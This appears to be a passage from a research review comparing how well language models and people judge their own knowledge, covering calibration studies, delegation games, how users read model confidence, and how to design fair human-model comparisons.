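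The ratio can also exceed 1 if the respondent gets new information after answering. For example, people sometimes notice a mistake right after making it, so their confidence reflects information they didn't use in their answer.

The M-ratio's most important limitation for the question of self-knowledge is that it doesn't reflect where the information behind a model's confidence comes from. If short, ambiguous sentences are hard for everybody, a model can get a good M-ratio by lowering its confidence whenever a sentence is short.

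### Confidence in oneself and in others

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* addresses this problem by comparing models' yes-or-no judgements. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how closely greater confidence went with better results, using Kendall's τ, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when it is perfect. On general-knowledge questions, τ averaged 0.037. The researchers calculated that τ would have been much higher if the models had been just as well calibrated but had no shared sense of difficulty, so almost all of the models' calibration came from something they shared.

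A further test used one or two typical models on each of six sets of questions. The researchers asked each model 20 times whether it could answer each question, and used its share of "yes" replies to predict whether it would succeed. They compared this prediction with one based on the share of all the tested models that replied "yes" when asked once. The group's replies predicted the individual model's results better in six of seven cases, and in the seventh there was almost no difference. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.62 from its own replies and 0.75 from the group's.

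This second result is weaker than it looks, because averaging over many models cancels out random errors. The average could therefore beat a model's own judgment even if that model had some private knowledge of itself. A better test would be whether adding the model's own confidence improves a prediction that already includes the group's. The models may also have had little private knowledge to find, because they had mostly learned the same things. On the general-knowledge questions, a single underlying factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in which questions they got right.

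Psychologists ran a similar test on people forty years earlier. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986), undergraduates tried to answer general-information questions. For the ones they couldn't answer, they rated their feeling of knowing, the sense that the answer is in memory somewhere. They then took a further test on those questions, such as recognising or relearning the answers. The researchers compared three predictors of each student's results: the student's own ratings, typical ratings from other people, and the actual difficulty of each question.

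The students' own ratings were better than other people's at predicting which answers the students would recognise, which suggests that they had some knowledge of their own memories. But a question's actual difficulty, meaning how many people know the answer, was a better predictor still.

These experiments are the closest thing to a matched comparison, and people did better in them. A student's feelings about her own memory were more informative than the average person's, while a model's confidence was usually less informative than the average model's. An important difference is that the students had already tried to answer and failed, whereas the models had to say whether they could answer before they tried. A failed attempt can produce a partial memory or a sense of familiarity. Nelson and colleagues' method also leaves out every question that a student answered, so it tests only part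 of students' self-knowledge.

Another person might also infer what someone knows from clues such as a long hesitation. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, therefore distinguished information that only the person has from behaviour that others can observe. They asked 106 people who had failed to recall some answers to predict which ones they would recognise in a multiple-choice test.

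A model's observable behaviour includes the reasoning it writes while deciding whether it can answer a question. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* reports that a simple statistical program predicted a model's success better than the model's own yes-or-no replies did on three of six sets of questions. The program used features of the question and of the written reasoning, such as its length and how often words like "maybe" and "wait" appeared. On legal questions, the program's AUROC was 0.79, while the model's own was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The program had the advantage of learning from examples with known results, but the models' text evidently contained information about their likely errors that their replies did not reflect.

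### Delegation games

All these tests of models depend on statements, and a model can learn from human writing what a modest or confident reply sounds like. Animals can't say how sure they are, so researchers infer their uncertainty from behaviour. They give an animal a test of perception or memory and let it skip trials. An animal that mostly skips the trials it would have failed seems to have some sense of its own uncertainty. Other experiments test whether animals prepare for the future, for instance by choosing a tool they will need later.

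Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, turned these methods into two games for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, aiming for the most right answers between them. Beforehand, the model sees a record of how the teammate did on similar questions. The best strategy is to delegate whenever the teammate is more likely to be right. Ackerman had already tested each model alone on the same questions, and so could check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

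Suppose that a model and its teammate would each get 50 of 100 questions right, and the model delegates half. If it chooses at random, the team still gets 50 right on average. If it delegates the 50 it would have got wrong, the team gets 75. If the correlation between the model answering a question itself and knowing the answer is 0.3, the model gets 32.5 of its 50 questions right on average and the teammate gets 25, for a total of 57.5, which is 30% of the possible gain.

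The best models did about that well. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same research, gives a highest correlation of 0.32. Some of this correlation could come from recognising hard questions, so in the later paper Ackerman removed whatever could be explained by the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models that reveal token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models' choices still reflected what they knew. The highest partial correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's token probabilities instead of its earlier right and wrong answers, the correlation rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did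 better.

But the models used this information badly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, even when the teammate was more reliable, which Ackerman suspects is a habit from training. Many models also followed misleading clues. Several were more likely to delegate factual questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those.

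The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell what it would have answered. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told that its answer was wrong, but isn't shown that answer. If it can work out what it said, it should choose something else. Some models would change their answer just because the prompt was different, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told that its earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best did so only about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini), none of the simpler strategies Ackerman tested, such as picking at random or choosing an implausible option, could explain the results on both sets of questions.

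No people played either game, and Ackerman lists comparable human studies as future work. Ackerman suspects that people would be better at judging whether they know a fact than whether they can solve a problem, a difference the models did not show.

Servajean and Servajean also studied choices, in a separate experiment where they told models that one of the two answers was risky. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other two models usually did too. If a model did this by switching some of its risky answers to safe ones at random, its d′ would drop. For example, switching half of them would lower a d′ of 2.0 to about 1.2. In 23 of 27 comparisons, the researchers found no clear change of practical importance in d′, so the models seem to have given up mainly the risky answers for which they had the weakest evidence. This is a modest kind of self-regulation,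 since a spam filter with an adjustable threshold does the same.

### Whether models have metacognition at all

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) write in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models "lack metacognition entirely". They reason that a model calculates which words are likely to come next, and that nothing in this process monitors errors or represents uncertainty about the truth. When a model writes "I'm not sure", they regard this as a probable string of words with no internal signal of confidence behind it. They also argue that a model always has to produce something, so it can't decline to judge as people can.

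A language model has to produce words, but they can be "I don't know" or a decision to delegate the question. Models make these choices unreliably and often answer when they should abstain. They still abstain or delegate more often on questions they would get wrong. A respondent with no means of tracking its own reliability would do no better than chance, so this is evidence that models can track theirs to some extent.

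Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that delegating is also just a pattern learned from text. Their claim would then be about the kind of process that produces the behaviour, and no improvement in the behaviour could refute it. They do say the wider problem they describe would remain even if a model's outputs were accurate and calibrated. Servajean and Servajean, by contrast, leave open whether models truly monitor themselves, because they think only the results matter for managing risk. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition in language models, so some of the disagreement is about what the word means. Cacioli counts any internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones as metacognition, and all four of the small models had such a signal. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* requires a model to have knowledge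 that is specific to that model and that it has without attempting the question.

If the argument is about internal processes, researchers need to look inside the models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemma 3 27B could answer a question or abstain. The researchers compared the model's internal activity when it was confident and when it was not, and used the difference to push it towards high or low confidence. It abstained on 66.5% of the questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

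This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no internal confidence signal. But the researchers defined confidence as the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The push may therefore have partly changed the preference for abstaining itself, which would make the change in abstention less surprising. The result shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but leaves some doubt about whether it is an assessment of the model's own knowledge.

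More decisive evidence against Quattrociocchi and colleagues would be an internal signal that predicts a model's own errors after controlling for which questions other models get wrong. Altering the signal would also have to affect whether the model abstains, but not which answer it prefers.

The case for a limited form of metacognition has a different weakness, which is that Ackerman accounted for how difficult people find each question but not for how difficult other language models find it. A model that had learned which questions language models usually fail could delegate sensibly without knowing anything about itself in particular. Adding other models' results on each question to Ackerman's analysis would test this. If the link between a model's knowledge and its choices disappeared, the Delegate Game would be evidence only of a good sense of difficulty. The pairwise comparisons suggest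 that at least some of the link would disappear, but they used single yes-or-no statements, which may reveal less than choices do.

At present, the claim that models have no working metacognition at all is the hardest to defend, but there is little evidence that any model knows much about itself in particular. People do seem to have some of this self-knowledge, judging by the students' ratings of their own memories. How much more they have than models is unknown, because none of these studies gave people and models the same test.

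## What users believe a model knows

Even if a model contains a signal that predicts its errors, the signal is of little use to someone who sees only the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that signal reaches the reader. Participants judged a model's knowledge rather than their own. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the results in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

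The study used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini (which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o). The first two answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of school, university and professional exam questions. GPT-4o-mini gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers picked 350 questions for each of the first two models and 336 for GPT-4o-mini, spread across the range of token probabilities in that model's answers so that it was unsure about many of them.

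The 301 participants each saw 40 questions, with the model's answer and usually an explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the token probability. Of the participants, 122 read the models' default explanations, and the other 179 read versions that the researchers had varied in length and wording.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues scored people's estimates and the model's token probabilities against the same answers. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference in AUROC, which measures how well the estimates or probabilities separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

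| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error, in points** | | | |
| Model's token probability | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People, wording matched to the model | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Model's token probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, wording matched to the model | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

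With default explanations, the calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mainly because people thought the models were right more often than they were. The gap for GPT-4o-mini was only about 2 points, although the paper describes the model's error as much lower than people's in every case. The two errors were similar in size for GPT-4o-mini even though its token probabilities were somewhat too low and people's estimates were often too high.

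The choice of questions partly explains why people overestimated the model. GPT-4o-mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions that the researchers started with, but on only 63% of the ones they selected. Someone who relied on the model's 85% record would have overestimated its accuracy on the selected questions by 22 points.

The discrimination gap is better evidence. It was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini. Too much general trust in a model can't explain the gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence. Selecting the questions didn't inflate the models' scores much either, since their AUROC on the full sets was between 0.73 and 0.85. People did only slightly better than chance at telling which answers to doubt. For GPT-3.5, those who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest,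 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Longer and less certain explanations

The other 179 participants read explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The explanations were long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), short (34 words), or limited to the answer and the statement of confidence. Less certain wording lowered people's estimates, as it should.

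Longer explanations raised people's estimates without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wordings regardless of the model's token probability, so "I am not sure" often accompanied an answer with a high token probability.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only those ratings where the wording happened to match the token probability. For GPT-3.5 this meant "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. As the table shows, people's AUROC rose for all three models, closing between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap. The improvement looks larger than it should because the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the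 cutoffs they tried, people's AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still above 0.59.

This was a simulation, and no participant used a model whose wording was reliable throughout. The reworded explanations also did not always give the model's real reasons. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to be unsure of a correct answer about two carts that collide and stick together, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions.

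Matching the model's wording to its token probability also did not make participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The matched wording helped them tell which answers to doubt, but they had no better answers to give, so they would have benefited only if they could look the answer up or leave the question blank.

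### Why the model's doubt does not reach the reader

One of the paper's illustrations shows how a model's explanation can leave out its uncertainty. The model gives option C a probability of 46%, the highest of any option, so it answers C. A second prompt includes the model's answer and requests an explanation. The explanation gives reasons for C but omits the 46%, and the reader estimates a 95% chance that C is right. The explanation might have sounded much the same if the model had given C a probability of 99%.

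Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write this way but did not test either. One is the training on human preferences described earlier, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that a model continues the text it has already produced, and the most likely continuation of a definite answer is an argument for it. The researchers compare this to the way people become more attached to an option once they have chosen it. The study's prompt may also have contributed, because it called for a justification and gave the model no reason to mention doubt.

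Other research has found the same confident style without such a prompt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that models systematically fail to convey uncertainty and that people rely on wrong answers as a result. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Asking a model for a numerical confidence rating therefore may not recover the uncertainty missing from its wording.

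### Limits of the study

All three models are now old, and newer ones may word their answers differently. The researchers told participants not to look up the trivia answers, and most participants lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and Peters note that people without expertise are worse at assessing other people's expertise, so specialists might have done better.

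The gaps also depend on token probability being a good measure of what the model knows. It was fairly good here, but it can be badly wrong in newer models tuned for chat. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied models that had to pick out puzzle pieces from a person's description. The token probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right. Asking separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one reduced the calibration error from 44 points to 15. If people's confidence had matched the token probabilities, the calibration gap would have been zero, but people would have been badly misled.

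### The same behaviour from a person and a machine

People might overestimate a model for reasons other than its assured wording. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, removed the wording. In their first experiment, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. The same rules generated both sets of choices and response times. Participants rated how confident each seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. They took a fast response as a sign of confidence in both, but rated the robot 54 on average and the person 46.

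The difference remained when the researchers dropped the pictures of the robot and the person and called the machine a "computer algorithm" (57 compared with 48). It was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had more people (63 compared with 59). There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

In another experiment, participants made their own choice, saw advice and could then change their minds. When the advice contradicted their choice, their odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from the algorithm.

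Colombatto and Fleming traced part of the effect to people's prior beliefs about machines' accuracy. They first showed participants one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the first as more confident (59 versus 55). This difference was smaller than the one between robot and person, though a few minutes of watching an algorithm may shape beliefs less than years of hearing about AI.

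None of these agents was a language model, and the ratings measure how sure an agent seemed rather than how likely it was to be right. Still, the results suggest that people give an answer some extra credit if it is labelled as coming from AI, even before they read it. Steyvers and colleagues never told participants that an explanation came from a person, so we can't tell how much of the overestimation in their study came from the label rather than the text.

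### How users respond to stated uncertainty

An obvious remedy is for models to say when they are unsure. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, who read recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and judged whether the model had picked the right piece. When people saw the model's original messages but not the board, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves, and their judgments had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

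The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt to the messages for moves they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while they still accepted 74% of correct ones. But no real model can identify exactly which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers instead added expressions of doubt based on the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at flagging errors, people's decisions did not improve.

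Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good. People apparently reacted to the hedge itself and had little ability to tell whether it was justified, so its value depended almost entirely on where it appeared.

In 2024, Kim and colleagues (not the group behind the medical study) tested the phrase "I'm not sure, but...", and researchers disagree about what the test showed. Poelitz and colleagues report that the phrase made people accept the model's answers less often without improving accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, say that it made people rely less on wrong answers. Both could be true if people became warier of right and wrong answers alike.

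Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people to answer eight hard medical questions each with help from GPT-4o-mini, which got half of them wrong. The participants could search the web, unlike those in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty, and the other groups saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

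Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, not less. Showing uncertainty for each step made them check other sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too hard. The scores may also have been poor, since the researchers deliberately used typical ones, which are often overconfident.

Users often do not notice when an AI system's stated confidence is wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people using an overconfident AI system recognised that it was overconfident. People using the overconfident system followed its advice more often than people using a well-calibrated one (70% of the time compared with 57%), but their accuracy improved less (by 7 points compared with 12).

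It is uncertain how far these results apply outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users type next but mostly don't show what they believe or decide.

### When users stop saying "I don't know"

A model's confidence can also change how people judge themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect lasted after the system was no longer present, and feedback on people's answers only partly reduced it.

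*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a similar effect on abstention in five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so following its advice would not be a sensible shortcut. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask for AI advice.

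In another experiment, people rated their confidence. Without AI, it averaged 30 out of 100 and they were right 28% of the time, so on average they judged themselves quite well. With AI, their confidence rose to 76, but they were right only 10% of the time.

Financial incentives helped only a little. In another experiment, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Those with access to AI abstained 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. The results were similar when the AI's advice appeared automatically.

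Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. False confidence could produce the same behaviour without changing the threshold. At these stakes, answering is worthwhile whenever confidence is above 50%, and people with AI advice were well above that. Comparing how often people with and without AI abstain at the same level of confidence would show which explanation is right.

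## What makes a comparison fair

The design of a test can affect whether people or models do better. The table lists the main comparisons that included people. A dash means no known reward or penalty.

| Comparison | People | Choice of questions | How each side showed its confidence | At stake | Measure | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers, majority vote of about five | Written to contain a trap | People marked questions unanswerable; systems used a tuned threshold | – | Overlap with the right answer (F1) | People in 2018, systems from 2019 |
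| SelfAware | Two volunteers | Collected from websites and quiz sets | People judged the question; models wrote a reply | – | F1 for unanswerable questions | People as published, but possibly level |
| GRACE survey | 15 quiz players | Written to defeat GPT-3.5 | People said whether they would buzz; models buzzed above a token probability | Points | Buzzes on right and wrong guesses | People |
| Cash and colleagues | 106 to 502 per study | Tasks likely to leave chatbots unsure | Same ratings from both | – | Error in estimated score, AUROC | Varied by chatbot |
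| Huff and Ulakci | 78 readers | Sentences that are easy to misread | Same ratings from both | – | Prediction of people's memory | People, predicting their own memory |
| BrainBench | 171 neuroscientists | Published summaries with altered results | People used a slider; researchers calculated perplexity for models | – | Rise of accuracy with confidence | Neither |
| Script concordance tests | 1,563 medical students and doctors | Existing test items | Same ratings from both | – | Agreement with an expert panel | Experienced doctors |
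| Feeling of knowing | Undergraduates, in a separate experiment from the models | General knowledge | Students gave ratings; models said yes or no | – | Own confidence compared with other respondents' | People |
| ForecastBench | 39 superforecasters | Prediction markets and data series | Probabilities from both | Ranking | Brier Index | About level in 2026 |
| Metaculus | A team of Pro Forecasters | Coming events | Probabilities from both | Ranking | Relative log score | About level in 2026 |

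In half of these comparisons, people and models showed their confidence in different ways. The designs also differ in so many other respects that the table alone can't show why people did better in only some of them.

### Choosing the questions

Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A researcher who wants a hard test keeps the 200 questions the model got wrong and only 50 of the ones it got right. The model's confidence on these 250 questions is still 80%, but its accuracy is only 20%, so the same model now looks overconfident by 60 percentage points.

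The same selection distorts people's results much less. If they also get 80% of the original questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they will get about 80% of the 250 right and still look perfectly calibrated. In practice, people and models find some of the same questions hard. People might get 65% of the model's misses right and about 84% of its successes, which still averages 80% over the 1,000 questions. They would then get 69% of the 250 right and look overconfident by 11 points, while the model would look overconfident by 60.

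The GRACE writers similarly revised their questions until GPT-3.5 failed. The choice of questions can just as easily put people at a disadvantage, for instance if a researcher collects common misconceptions. In 1991, the psychologist Gigerenzer and his colleagues described conditions under which people's overconfidence can appear, disappear or turn into underconfidence.

Selecting questions by whether the answers were right distorts the measured calibration. A researcher can instead select by confidence alone, taking equal numbers of questions at 60%, 70% and 80%, without changing the calibration at each level.

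Discrimination is more sensitive to the mix of questions. A respondent who gets half of 100 questions right, and whose confidence is unrelated to which answers are right, has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose we add 50 very easy questions, which the respondent answers correctly with high confidence, and 50 impossible ones, which the respondent gets wrong with low confidence. The AUROC rises to 0.875, although the respondent is no better at judging the original 100. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* reports that removing the questions on which all the models agreed made the link between confidence and performance collapse on every set of questions.

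Researchers can also distort the selection of questions by discarding replies after a test. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) dropped replies they could not parse and kept only the questions that all 11 models had answered in a usable form. This left 86 of the 230 logic problems taken from the American law school admission test. If harder problems produced more unusable replies, the remaining 86 were easier than the full set. They also left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with words like "maybe", because their plan had no rule for scoring them, though a study of confidence should have scored those replies.

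To avoid these problems, researchers can draw questions at random from a defined source before anyone answers them, and keep every question they draw. This requires a very large test. A model that gets 98% of the questions right makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000, so collecting 200 mistakes takes 10,000 questions. No volunteer would answer that many, but researchers could divide them among several hundred people.

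### Difficulty and the hard-easy effect

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In their general-knowledge tests, people were overconfident when they got less than about 75% of the questions right and underconfident when they got more. So if a model gets 90% of a test right and people get 60%, the people may look more overconfident only because they find the test harder.

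At least part of the effect is regression to the mean. Confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy, so it usually changes less than accuracy does from one test to another. Let a be the share of right answers on a particular test, m the average share over all tests, and b the respondent's average overconfidence. If confidence changes by k points for every point of accuracy, then

confidence = m + b + k(a − m)

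and subtracting a gives

overconfidence = b − (1 − k)(a − m)

Whenever k is below 1, overconfidence rises as tests get harder. For example, a respondent with no overall bias, an average accuracy of 70% and a k of 0.5 will state 60% confidence on a hard test where 50% of the answers are right, which is 10 points too high. On an easy test where 90% are right, the respondent will state 80%, which is 10 points too low.

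Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) worked out mathematically when the effect must occur and concluded that all types of judges show it under most conditions. Finding it in both people and models is therefore poor evidence that they judge their knowledge the same way.

Luck can exaggerate the link between difficulty and overconfidence if researchers measure both from the same answers. Someone who has a 70% chance of getting each question right, and always predicts seven out of ten, will sometimes get five and sometimes nine. A researcher who labels the tests with five right answers "hard" and those with nine "easy" will find 20 percentage points of overconfidence on the hard tests and 20 points of underconfidence on the easy ones. Measuring difficulty from other respondents' answers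 avoids this problem, but it requires more respondents.

Models show the hard-easy effect too. Across six sets of questions, the models that Michael and colleagues tested in 2026 stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. One of the sets, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and asks the model to guess their age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculate the real probability from American life tables. A wider margin makes the question easier without changing the task. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and it was 92.0%. Between these two margins, the rise in stated confidence divided by the rise in real probability gives a k of about 0.56.

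The average hides a large difference between models. The paper measures how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty, which corresponds roughly to 1 − k. This rate averaged 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six others. Claude Haiku 3 had a rate of 0.996, meaning its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its confidence almost fully, with a rate of 0.05. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen the life tables in training and that the task is unusual.

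*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern in 12 models on a standard and a hard set of tasks. Every model was more overconfident on the hard set. The Claude model went from 3 points of underconfidence to 20 points of overconfidence, and a small Qwen model went from 41 points of overconfidence to 63.

It is harder to establish whether models adjust less than people do. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, conclude that models adjust less, after testing three of them on school, college and expert science questions. But the human figures come from a 2008 study by Don Moore and Paul Healy, whose questions Xu and colleagues could not obtain, so the models answered different ones. The choice of questions affects k because differences in difficulty are easier to see in some sets than in others. Anyone can tell that a doctoral examination is harder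 than a primary-school sum, but two trivia questions may look equally hard until you try them. The difference that Xu and colleagues found could therefore come from the questions rather than from a difference between models and people. LifeEval can't show whether models adjust less than people, because no people took it.

### Why matching accuracy can backfire

A researcher might try to remove the effect of difficulty by giving the model harder questions until both sides get the same share right. But two tests with the same average accuracy can offer very different opportunities for self-assessment. In this invented example, the respondent to each test knows the exact chance of being right on every question:

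| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 100% on 50 questions, 50% on the other 50 | 75% on all 100 |
| Expected right answers | 75 | 75 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.19 |

Both respondents assess themselves perfectly. If people took Test 1 and a model took Test 2, the people would seem to have much better discrimination, but only because Test 1 gave them something to discriminate between. Different sets of questions also differ in their subjects and number of traps. If the researcher chooses the model's questions based on which ones it got wrong, the selection effect returns.

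A better method is to give everyone the same questions and include some weaker models, so that each group of people can be compared with a model of similar accuracy. The result then describes the weaker models, which may not assess themselves as the best ones do. Researchers can also use a task like LifeEval, where they can adjust the difficulty for each respondent by changing the margin, but such tasks are rare and narrow. The M-ratio also corrects for accuracy, but only for suitable tasks and with many answers.

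### Wording, instructions and incentives

Models' confidence depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. In *Beyond Confidence*, the choice of question determined whether the Llama model appeared overconfident or underconfident on the standard tasks. Its self-assessment was 25 points too high when the question was about confidence, 15 points too high when it was about ability and 12 points too low when it was about effort.

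Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence by separating the confidence question from the task. They showed a model ten questions, asked how many it could answer correctly, and collected the answers separately. For GPT-4o, this lowered the average calibration error from 23 points to 13, a reduction of 43%. (The paper gives 58%, but it seems to have swapped the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3. The results for individual subjects give 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude.)

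Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six openly available models with identical answers, presented either as the model's or as the user's. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer was presented as the model's. A test would therefore favour the models if people rated their own answers while models rated answers that seemed to come from someone else.

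Asking people and models the same question in the same words doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because the wording may suit one side better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that a model's apparent metacognition may reflect the prompt template or shortcuts specific to one test. Researchers can try several wordings and report the range of results. This is easy with models, but people remember a question they have already answered, so each wording needs a new group of participants.

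Differences in incentives can also make a comparison unfair. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models using the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities. That reward works only if the respondent knows the scoring rule and wants a good score. Researchers can pay people according to their scores, but there is no clear equivalent for models. Still, Kalai and colleagues found that models abstain more when the prompt states a higher penalty, so researchers should at least tell both people and models the rule.

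People remain overconfident even when money is at stake. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that when people were 90% confident in an answer, they were typically right only about 75% of the time. In some experiments, people were willing to bet money on answers they called certain, though about 20% of those answers were wrong.

Bets may reveal more than confidence ratings do. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon points out that a model might state well-calibrated confidence and then ignore it when choosing what to do. A bet tests the choice directly, but inferring confidence from it requires assuming that the respondent is rational and indifferent to risk. A cautious person who is 80% sure might still refuse a bet that makes money on average whenever the chance of winning is above 75%. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying in lottery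 tickets for a single fixed prize, since each extra ticket then adds the same amount to the chance of winning, though some participants will misunderstand the scheme.

### Search tools, memory and training

Internet access changes both what people can answer and how well they judge their own answers. In *Distributed Metacognition*, Dunn had 194 people answer general-knowledge questions from memory and with the internet. With the internet, they were more overconfident and worse at telling which of their answers were right. Comparing people who have a search engine with a model that doesn't would therefore distort the results for both knowledge and self-assessment.

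People and models should have the same tools, but allowing both to search turns a memory test into a test of searching. Banning search limits the test to what respondents already know, though researchers must supervise the people taking it, since those working at home can look things up.

Memory of earlier questions also affects the comparison. Someone who has just answered 30 questions knows roughly how hard the test is and may have noticed that it contains many trick questions. Many tests of models put every question in a new conversation, so the model has no such record. Researchers can keep the earlier questions and replies in the prompt, though this makes the test take longer and cost more. They then also need to vary the order of the questions, because several easy ones early on could raise confidence in all the later answers. Alternatively, they can ask each person only one question,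 but then they can't measure any individual's calibration.

Training can affect how both language models and people express uncertainty. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems, reports that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found similar harm in the models they tested. A student used to exams with a "don't know" option may use it more readily than one who has always had to guess.

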